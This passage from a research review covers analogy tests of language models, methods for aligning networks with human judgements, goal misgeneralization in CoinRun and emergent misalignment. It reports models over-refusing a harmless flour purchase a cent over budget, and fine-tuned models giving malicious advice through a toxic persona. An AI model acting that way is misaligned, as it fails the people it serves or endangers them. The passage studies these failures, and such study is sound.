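| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Different people completed each version, so the rise from 71.5% to 77.1% doesn't necessarily mean that moving the blank helped. But the change certainly didn't hurt people as it hurt the models. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it probably hadn't misread the layout.

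The models' steady scores with symbols are evidence that they had not merely memorised runs of digits. But the symbol version left out problems in which digits rise or fall by a fixed amount, because symbols have no natural order. Webb and colleagues had found those problems harder than others for both students and GPT-3, so leaving them out could have hidden a small drop in scores.

### Whether counting was the obstacle

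In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To see that xylk has changed by two places, a solver must find k and b in the list and count how far apart they are. In their test, GPT-4 gave the correct interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

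The researchers then let GPT-4 write and run code, which it usually used to look up the letters' positions. It now did about as well as people, with no significant difference. Without code, it had given the expected answer to 21.7% of the problems. The code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code and not from another feature of that version. Reasoning in words before answering helped GPT-4 a little but left it well below people.

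The test with code was small, with only 120 problems. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in a preprint of the reply, list 50 errors, or about 58% correct. Nine of those errors came from the ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a string with the letter two places after the last one. It hadn't used code to check the interval and wrongly assumed it was one place. This fits the explanation that counting was the obstacle.

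Two other findings, from Lewis and Mitchell's earlier paper *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), seem to conflict with that explanation. When asked about the paper's shuffled alphabets, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. Yet it couldn't solve problems that required only the next letter.

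One possible answer is that finding a rule and applying it need different skills. A model told to give the letter after k only has to read off w, but a model shown k and w must recognise that they are neighbours before it can consider the next-letter rule. A model that misses this may have no better rule than "replace the last letter with w". Its literal answer would then reflect a failure to notice the relation rather than a preference for the literal rule. The same doubt arose when text-davinci-002 ignored final punctuation marks.

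The critics and Webb's group can both be right about their own results. Hodel and West, and Lewis and Mitchell, showed that the models' choice of rule depended on a familiar alphabet far more than people's did. Webb and colleagues showed that much of this dependence came from the preliminary step of counting letters, and that GPT-4 usually found the rule people prefer once it could write code for that step. They concede that people don't count letters by writing code, but argue that turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, such as letters into numbers, is a very human approach. Their reply covers only letter strings, so it doesn't explain why moving the blank in a digit matrix had such a large effect.

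The dispute also leaves open how much an unfamiliar alphabet affects people. Hodel and West's students did about as well when the letter moved two places as when it moved one, but in Webb and colleagues' study, the 97 people given two-place problems did significantly worse than the 99 given one-place problems. Hodel and West's students may have benefited from practice, because each solved the ordinary problems and both altered kinds.

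### Wrong answers that follow a rule

An answer marked wrong can still fit the example perfectly. In the earlier of their two papers, Lewis and Mitchell looked for literal rules in people's wrong answers. The table shows some of the literal answers they found alongside the expected ones.

| Example | String to change | Expected answer | Literal answer | Literal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
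| fghi → fghj | efgh | efgi | efgj | Replace the last letter with j |
| bfghi → efghi | hirkl | hijkl | eirkl | Replace the first letter with e |
| gghijk → ghijk | klmnno | klmno | lmnno | Remove the first letter |
| bcfed → bcdef | vtusw | stuvw | vtwsu | Swap the third and fifth letters |

They then sorted 184 of people's wrong answers, and roughly 150 from each of two models, into four groups.

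| Kind of wrong answer | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows another rule that fits the example | 38.6% | 22.0% | 5.8% |
| Follows a rule that doesn't fit the example | 14.7% | 32.7% | 31.0% |
| No clear rule, but related to the string | 34.2% | 42.7% | 55.5% |
| Unrelated to the string | 12.5% | 2.7% | 7.7% |

People's alternative rules were also more varied than GPT-4's, which were all literal. Some people instead noticed how far a letter had moved and moved the matching letter by the same amount. In the second example above, b moves three places to e, so they might move h three places and answer kirkl.

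These percentages are shares of wrong answers, and the models gave many more wrong answers than people did. Combining the percentages with the accuracy scores gives an estimate for all answers to the simplest problems, but it is rough because the researchers sampled the models' errors about evenly across problem types and alphabets, not in proportion to how often they occurred.

| | Expected rule | Another rule that fits | No rule that fits |
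| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 3% | 48% |

When people followed a rule that fit the example, they chose the expected one nearly 90% of the time. GPT-4 did so almost 80% of the time, and GPT-3 about 94%. People and these models therefore differed most in how often they found any rule that fit. Their preferences among fitting rules were much closer, although a model might give the expected answer on easy problems and a literal one only when it had missed the pattern.

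When GPT-4 used code, its errors looked more like people's. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, and compared this with the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found in people. (The preprint gave 46%.) The match is less precise than it looks, because with about 50 errors the uncertainty is around 13 percentage points either way, and the people had solved a different set of problems.

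In the preprint, 22 of the 23 errors that followed an alternative rule came from problems that involved sorting letters or correcting one that was out of place. These problems have an obvious literal reading based on position, such as "swap the second and fourth letters". A different selection of problems could therefore greatly change the overall percentage for both people and models.

### Children and unfamiliar symbols

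Children know less about alphabets than adults or language models do. If performance depended on familiarity, children should do at least as badly with new symbols as the models. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models. Each attempted five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then matching puzzles with Greek letters and with an invented list of symbols. The table shows how often they gave the expected answer.

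| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Claude 3.5 and Gemma 2 performed much like the children on the Latin alphabet but fell behind them on the other alphabets. The children did no worse with symbols than with letters.

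In one puzzle, ab changes to ac, and the solver has to change gh in the same way. The expected answer is gi, and the literal one is gc. Across all the puzzles, children and adults almost never gave a literal answer, but the models gave one in 5% (Claude 3.5) to 21% (Gemma 2) of their answers. The models' prompt included a worked example in which a changes to b and j changes to k. A literal rule would have changed j to b, so this example should have steered the models away from literal answers. The human participants practised on the same item, but without feedback.

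Stevenson and colleagues found no literal answers from people, which is surprising because the adults in Lewis and Mitchell's study gave some. The difference may be because Stevenson and colleagues left out sorting and correcting, the two tasks that produced nearly all of GPT-4's alternative answers in Webb's count.

Counting seems to explain only part of the models' difficulty. Claude 3.5 named the letters before and after a given one about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. Models had no trouble with symbols when the rule was repetition, which doesn't require knowing their order. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the models did not carry over the idea that an alphabet is an ordered sequence.

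The models also had to answer within a few words, at a temperature of 0, and without code. People could take their time and look at the symbols. For the Greek alphabet, people saw the letters, while the models read names such as "alpha". The result therefore applies to models that answer immediately. Many newer models reason at length before answering, and Lewis and Mitchell also left reasoning models for later work.

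Children's wrong answers were stranger than the models'. When cd changed to bd, three children changed mmnn to mm, while GPT-4o sometimes produced lmmn, which is closer to the expected llnn. Scoring errors by their distance from the expected answer would make the models' errors look more sensible than the children's, even though the children coped better with new symbols.

### Word analogies with two readings

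Word analogies can be ambiguous in the same way. The answer to "Diary is to person as biography is to what?" is "author" if the relevant relation is that the person writes the diary, or "subject" if it is that the diary is about the person. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people answered "author" and language models answered "subject". People and models split similarly on other analogies in which one thing represents another, and human raters didn't consistently prefer either group's reading.

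To compare answers, the researchers represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with, and averaged the lists for each group. Of the six models, the two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, were closest to people, with similarity scores of 0.825 and 0.824. The other four were only slightly further away, scoring between 0.781 and 0.817. All six fell clearly short of the average similarity between two random halves of the human answers, which was 0.898.

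This measure compares the centre of each set of answers but not their spread, which was narrower for the models than for people. Some of the human variety consists of poor answers, so a narrower spread isn't simply a failure to be human-like. Raters scored GPT-5-mini's answers 0.18 points higher than people's on a seven-point scale, even though its most frequent answers were no better than people's most frequent answers.

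Other uncommon answers reflect a different but reasonable reading of the analogy. When asked what is to childhood as a cradle is to infancy, people named places to sleep, such as a bunk bed, and models named places to play, such as a playground. Raters liked both about equally. The ratings may undervalue some good answers. Liu and colleagues warn that people tend to mark down a valid reading if a more obvious one comes to mind first.

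A model that gives a narrow range of answers can fail people who want it to guess what they mean, and average ratings don't show this. Suppose a model always gives people's most frequent answer, which makes up 64% of their responses on average. No other answer would match more people, but the remaining 36% would get an answer they hadn't thought of or didn't want, and asking again would produce the same one.

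## Making a network's choices more like people's

Training can change a network's preferences. Training on repainted photographs made ResNet-50 favor shape when classifying images, and training on ambiguous prompts taught davinci to use clarifying examples. Lake and Baroni's training tasks led a network to interpret invented words with some of the same biases as people. In each case, the researchers trained and tested the network on much the same kind of ambiguity. Other methods try to teach something broader, such as people's sense of which things are alike. These broader methods differ in what they require from people and in which mismatches with human choices they leave.

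### Training on what people find similar

If a network represents lizards as more like leaves than like dogs, it will tend to extend a lizard's label to leaves. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found a standard image network that placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Their method, AligNet, retrains such networks on human judgements of similarity:

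1. Collect judgements. The researchers used THINGS, an existing dataset in which 12,340 people saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. It has 4.7 million responses about 1,854 objects.
2. Estimate how sure people were. Each response is a single choice, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely people were to pick each of the three pictures.
3. Adjust a "teacher". This is a large pretrained image network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, x. The researchers found a transformation, x′ = Wx + b, that made the teacher's choices match people's probabilities. They penalised large distortions so that the teacher kept its finer distinctions.
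4. Have the teacher judge new pictures. The researchers sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew 10 million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave probabilities for each set.
5. Fine-tune other networks to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The teacher's choice in step 3 depends on the similarity S of each pair of pictures, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For pictures i, j and k,

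P(i and j are the most alike) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

and k is then the odd one out. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the networks learn these probabilities rather than single choices, they can also learn where people hesitate.

To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The table shows how often the networks' choices matched the majority's. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

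| The three pictures | One person | Networks before | Networks after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From broadly different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| From the same category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

The gain was largest for broad categories. The retrained networks agreed with the majority more often than an individual person did, but so would any network that always gave the majority's answer. The networks' uncertainty is better evidence that they became more like people. On the broad categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 before retraining to about 0.5 afterwards.

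The retrained networks also classified pictures more accurately. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten sets of pictures. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people find easier. All the networks did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. These scores measure accuracy against the datasets' labels, though, so they don't show that the networks choose between two rules as people do.

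Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context. This matters for the dax problem because young children's preference for shape depends on whether they hear a name, and one fixed set of similarities can't reproduce that. The similarities also represent the average person, while individuals and cultures may differ.

### Whether closeness to people helps in general

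Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether networks that are closer to people learn better from a few examples. Their theory imagines a teacher who describes a new object to a learner only by comparisons, such as "it is more like a cat than like a car". If the learner's own similarities contradict a share ε of these comparisons, each comparison carries this much usable information, in bits:

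1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

A learner that disagrees with the teacher on 10% of comparisons needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons as one that always agrees. At 30% disagreement it needs about 8.4 times as many, and at 50% it can't learn at all. At 90% the figure is back to 1.9, because a learner that knows it disagrees on most comparisons can reverse them. The theory predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst performance from learners that agree with the teacher about half the time.

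Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image networks with over 425,000 human similarity judgements, and found that the networks most and least like people learned better from a few examples than those in between. Robustness followed the same pattern. The table shows the average accuracy of the five networks closest to people, the five nearest the average and the five furthest from people.

| Test pictures | Closest | Average | Furthest |
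| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The theory may not explain the curve. It predicts a low point where learner and teacher disagree on half of all comparisons, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured each network's distance from the average network, which needn't be at 50%. A network could also be far from people without reversing their similarity judgments, if it had found another good way to organise pictures.

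A network's closeness to people predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example, and less when the new pictures were unlike those in the similarity judgements. The study compares existing networks, so it can't show how moving a given network closer to people would affect it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that moving a distant network only slightly closer could make it worse. AligNet did change the networks, and most of its results were improvements.

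A network can learn well without learning as people do. The BEiT family of networks was very unlike people and still learned well from few examples. Such a network may resolve an ambiguity in a way that no user expects.

### Transferring a prior

Similarity judgements give a network information about which things belong together, but not about which rules people find natural. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases in Machines*, took information about those rules from people's descriptions. Their networks learned by trial and error to uncover hidden patterns on small grids. Some patterns reflected people's expectations, and others had similar statistics but no structure that people would recognise. Networks trained on many such grids can learn to uncover the patterns well without favouring the ones people favour.

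Kumar and colleagues also trained the networks to predict a numerical summary of how a person had described the grid. A phrase such as "a diagonal line" treats several squares as one thing, so a network that predicts it has to represent the line. This training made the networks' behaviour more human-like, and so did replacing the descriptions with short computer programs that drew the patterns, provided the programs could build up reusable parts. Mechanical descriptions and programs without reusable parts helped less, so the benefit seems to come from the abstract concepts rather than from extra training signals in general. But somebody has to supply descriptions for each new kind of task, and people can't always put into words why one pattern seems more natural than another.

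In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) started from a prior that researchers had written down. It assigned a probability to each of many artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. To build this prior into a network's starting weights, they drew a language from the prior, let the network learn it from a few strings, adjusted the starting weights so that the network would learn better next time, and repeated this with many other languages.

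The dax problem shows why this works. Suppose a researcher wants a network to favour shape over colour by 3 to 1. The researcher creates many small naming tasks whose examples fit both rules, and makes shape the right answer in three quarters of them. The examples don't distinguish the two kinds of task, so the network predicts best by giving shape a probability of 75%.

McCoy and Griffiths's network learned new artificial languages from few examples, much as the Bayesian model does. Unlike that model, it could also learn from millions of words of real English, where its special starting weights gave it a slight advantage over an ordinary network. The method's main limit is that someone has to know the prior. Psychologists could measure a 3-to-1 preference for shape, but nobody can write down everything people assume when they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

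### Changing what the network has to predict

A developer might avoid collecting human judgements altogether by choosing a training objective that favours human-like preferences. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, compared two objectives for image networks. Discriminative training teaches a network to predict the label y from the picture x. Generative training teaches it how probable the picture itself is. The two add up to a model of pictures and labels together:

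log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The researchers put the two terms on a comparable scale, then gave the discriminative term a weight of 1 − α and the generative term a weight of α. They varied α from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative) in steps of 0.1, which gave 11 networks with the same design and training data. Networks in earlier comparisons had usually differed in design or training data as well as in objective. In each of six comparisons with people, a network trained on a mixture of the two terms matched best.

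| Comparison with people | Best α |
| --- | --- |
| Which parts of a picture matter for recognising it | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which distorted patch looks more like the original | 0.6 |
| Which distorted pictures people get wrong | About 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape against texture | About 0.5–0.6 |
| How people's answers to unclear pictures are spread | 0.8 |

No single setting is best for all six, so a developer who tunes a network to match people's uncertainty will get a weaker match in which parts of a picture it uses. The exact values are also uncertain, because each setting had one network per set of training pictures, and Ritter and colleagues found that random starting weights alone can change a network's preferences.

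The result for shape is more relevant to underspecified tasks. The preference for shape rose steadily with α, which doesn't really fit the idea that an intermediate α works best. The best mixtures reached a shape score of nearly 0.7, compared with about 0.96 for people. The best α was lower than this trend suggests, apparently because the comparison also took accuracy into account. The purely generative network never learned to categorise, so its shape score means little.

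Chang Ortega and colleagues attribute the trend to what each objective rewards. A patch of fur is often enough to predict the label "cat", but estimating the probability of a whole picture also requires detecting whether its parts form a cat. To test this explanation, they altered cue-conflict pictures step by step to raise the probability each network assigned to them. This made networks with α of at least 0.3 classify the pictures by shape more often and had almost no effect on the purely discriminative network.

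Blurring the input is a simpler change that may achieve some of the same effect. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite Wolff and colleagues (2026), who found that blurring a discriminative network's input partly reproduces the apparent advantages of generative networks. Hermann and colleagues had also raised the shape score by training with blurred pictures. Either way, changing the objective shifts many preferences at once, so a developer can't use it to correct only one.

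### Training on exceptions to a rule

Suppose a friend asks someone to buy flour for a birthday cake and to spend no more than $10, but the shop charges $10.01. The literal rule and the one the friend probably had in mind lead to the same choice at $9 or $25, but not at $10.01. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) tested this case in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* and found that 92.3% of people bought the flour, while most language models refused.

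The experiment had ten such scenarios, each with six degrees of exception. 303 people in the United States answered one version of each. The researchers then tried to bring models closer to people's answers. Telling models to reason by an ethical framework mostly failed. When told to consider consequences, GPT-4o still refused the flour because the friend might be upset. Step-by-step moral reasoning only reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

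Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained models on one scenario at a time, using either people's yes-or-no answers (labels) or their full responses with reasons (explanations). The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Labels | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
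| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

For GPT-4o, 50 explanations made its choices more like people's than 303 labels did. An explanation such as "It's only a penny more" identifies the feature that mattered, while a label of "yes" doesn't. But Gemini did slightly better with 303 labels than with 303 explanations. DiSorbo and colleagues state in their abstract that explanations were critical, though their results support this only for GPT-4o. In the discussion they suggest that more labels can make up for the missing reasons, but this doesn't explain why GPT-4o gained so little from 303 labels.

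Some of the improvement may come from a difference in temperature. The untrained models ran at temperature 0, which can turn a slight leaning towards refusal into a 100% refusal rate. The main results for the fine-tuned models apparently come from a higher temperature.

The last row of the table is the most interesting, because a model trained on flour prices also moved closer to people on other questions, such as whether to accept a torn shirt. DiSorbo and colleagues believe a further analysis rules out the possibility that the models just learned to say yes more often, since people's refusals depend on how serious the exception is. But the untrained models' errors were mostly too strict, so the scenarios gave little opportunity to catch a model that had become too lenient. The human answers also came from ordinary members of the public, and a company that wants its returns policy applied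 to the letter would not regard those answers as the intended ones.

### Asking instead of guessing

All of these methods try to improve a model's guess, but a model could instead ask people what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. The 388 participants were divided among three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions in one version, asked open questions in another, and made up examples for people to judge in a third.

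The researchers scored the probability that GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer. Scores were generally higher after questioning people than with no information about them, although for email addresses only the made-up examples gave a statistically significant gain. The advantage over instructions that people wrote themselves was less clear, with questioning doing better in 6 of 10 comparisons at the end of the session. Yes-or-no questions did better than written instructions in every subject, but the moral study was too small to establish the difference there.

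People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and sometimes less. The questions also helped with cases they hadn't considered. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written instructions than with no information. A person's instructions can thus fail to match the rule they intend, and asking about a made-up example may reveal the mismatch before it causes a mistake.

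Asking questions can show a model where a user differs from most people, which a shared bias can't do. The participants disagreed with one another about many of the test cases, roughly as much on average as a group that splits 77 to 23. A model with the typical person's preferences would still be wrong about everyone in the minority. Where nearly everyone agrees, as with flour that costs a cent too much, a question would mostly waste the user's time.

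A model doesn't need to share people's preference between two rules if it can ask a user about a case where the rules differ. To do this, it has to recognize that both rules fit, and the user has to know the answer and give it before the model acts. The answer then works like the purple diamond in the dax problem. Recognizing that both rules fit is the difficult part. A model can ask about only a few of the rules that fit, so it still needs a human-like sense of which ones are worth raising. GPT-4 was instructed to ask questions and was given the subject in advance, whereas the data-science agents that Stoisser and colleagues tested had to detect the ambiguity during ordinary work, and they didn't mention it.

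### Testing on a new kind of ambiguity

A developer can't collect judgements about every ambiguity that users will create, so the important test is whether a network makes human-like choices on kinds of ambiguity that were absent from its training. New examples of a kind it was trained on are a much easier test. DiSorbo and colleagues' models were tested on new scenarios, but every scenario was about whether to bend a stated rule. The AligNet networks matched people on several tasks besides the one they were trained on, but those tasks were also about similarity.

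A harder test would use items on which people prefer the opposite of what the training encouraged. A model trained on exceptions could be tested on a limit that people enforce strictly, such as the maximum dose of a medicine. A network trained on similarity judgements could be shown the same ambiguous objects with and without a new name, to check whether its preference for shape changes as children's does. A model that asks questions could be tested on ambiguities that its instructions never mention, mixed with clear requests so that it can't score well by always asking.

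People would have to answer the same items. The network would also have to answer them before the training, because a pretrained model may already share some of people's preferences. The researchers should choose the items before they see the trained network's answers. Otherwise they could easily keep the kinds of ambiguity on which the training happened to help.

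## How trained behaviour extends beyond the training examples

Training examples can leave open both how a system will label things and how it will act. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. If pursuing either of two goals would have earned the same reward throughout training, the rewards don't determine which one the agent will pursue when the goals conflict.

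*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal, so it earns little reward. This differs from a loss of skill, where the agent might get stuck or run into an enemy.

### A coin at the end of the level

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" both fitted every level, even though the levels varied a great deal in other ways.

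Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting how often the agent got the coin would have hidden much of this behaviour, because the coin sometimes lies on the route to the right, and those levels can't show which goal the agent is pursuing. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and this small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

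The goal "go to the end wall" also fitted the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned this goal by making the wall passable, and the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore generalized differently from the same training levels.

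Another of their experiments closely resembles the dax problem. An agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, so it could identify the target by colour or by shape. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. People tend to extend names by shape, but the maze involved no names, and young children's preference for shape is weaker when no name is given. The test also used only one pair of objects.

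Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and its training algorithm. They did not give people the same training. A person would probably go for the coin, but partly because people know what coins are for in video games, whereas the agent had only the picture on the screen and the reward.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

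In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, found a much broader effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had an unmentioned security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers asked one what to do about an annoying husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

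The fine-tuned GPT-4o models gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes a control experiment that kept the same insecure code but changed the requests. The user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Models fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

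The control result can be explained by which rules fit each set of examples. A helpful programmer wouldn't hide a flaw in someone's code, so the original examples fit a model that writes bad code or one that is malicious in general, but not a helpful one. In the control examples, the user asks for insecure code, so "do what the user asks" fits too, and the model already followed that rule.

Betley and colleagues later found other narrow sets of examples with broad effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes one case, in which fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to behave as if it were living in the 19th century.

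| Training examples | Narrower or intended rule | Another rule that fits | Item that separates them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels with the coin at the right-hand end | Reach the coin | Go right | A level with the coin elsewhere |
| Mazes with a yellow line | Go to the line | Go to the yellow object | A red line and a yellow gem |
| Requests answered with insecure code | Write insecure code | Be malicious in general | "What is your wish?" |
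| Outdated bird names | Use old names for birds | Answer as someone from the 19th century would | "What year is it?" |

The term "intended rule" suits CoinRun better than the insecure-code case, because nobody wanted a model to write insecure code for its own sake. In the insecure-code case, the narrow rule is the one observers expected the model to learn. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the usual expectation that fine-tuning on a narrow task will change how a model does that task and little else.

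### How often the effect appears

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the fine-tuning data. In the original experiments, GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code. Bad medical or financial advice had a stronger effect than insecure code, and Quanta Magazine reports a rate of 40% for models fine-tuned on such advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, sports and finance data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 27.3% and 34.5% of questions outside those subjects, respectively. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models.

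Measurement adds to the variation. A language model usually judges the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that the results depend on the choice of judge and the cut-off for "misaligned". Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities, and this damage can be hard to tell apart from misalignment.

Fine-tuning on some harmless examples has also produced low rates of misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports that a judge counted 5.9% of coherent answers as misaligned after fine-tuning on data about aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on data about scatological ones. These figures are similar to some published rates for insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers led to broad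 misalignment, but the downvoted ones had a larger effect.

If well-regarded chemistry answers can have this effect, it doesn't come entirely from extending bad examples to bad behaviour in general. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found no misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4o on correct advice, and broad misalignment after fine-tuning it on incorrect advice in the same subjects. It also used a stricter definition of misalignment, requiring malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A rate of 5% may therefore partly reflect the disturbance that any fine-tuning can cause, but a rate of 30% or 40% after bad advice is much harder to explain that way.

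### Why a model might extend the examples so broadly

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model can already produce. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these was active when the model processed text with a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in open models to stories about villains in pretraining text.

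The effect also occurs when the model isn't given bad answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving inaccurate advice. It became misaligned too, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a persona such as a "bad boy".

Giordani suggests instead that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the model's earlier training in good behaviour. He compared three versions of a Qwen model: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and the instruction-trained version after further fine-tuning on insecure code. The base and insecure-code versions assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-trained version assigned it a much lower probability.

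Two findings count against erosion as a full explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of base and misaligned models question by question and found an average correlation of only about 0.3, so the misaligned models had not simply reverted to base-model behaviour. The persona and erosion accounts could both still be partly right, since fine-tuning might weaken the helpful assistant and strengthen a malicious character at the same time.

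Neither account fully explains why the model doesn't learn the narrow rule. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one subject. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. None of the resulting models fitted the training data equally well while behaving much better elsewhere.

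*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives more reason to think the problem can be avoided. In most of the cases it examined, the model learned the target task before it became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because a model usually fits its training data slightly less well when training stops early. The model may adopt the broad rule as part of its last improvements on the narrow task.

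### Training that extended as intended

Surprising failures attract more attention than training that works, so the published cases don't show how often training goes wrong. Some of the same experiments produced the intended result after a small change. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, as its designers wanted, even though it had never seen one near the start.

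A little variety in the training examples isn't always enough to stop an agent from relying on the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

Language models can also generalize broadly from a narrow set of good examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment, and examples unrelated to the misalignment could also work. This may have been an easy case, though, because the model was returning to behaviour it had already learned.

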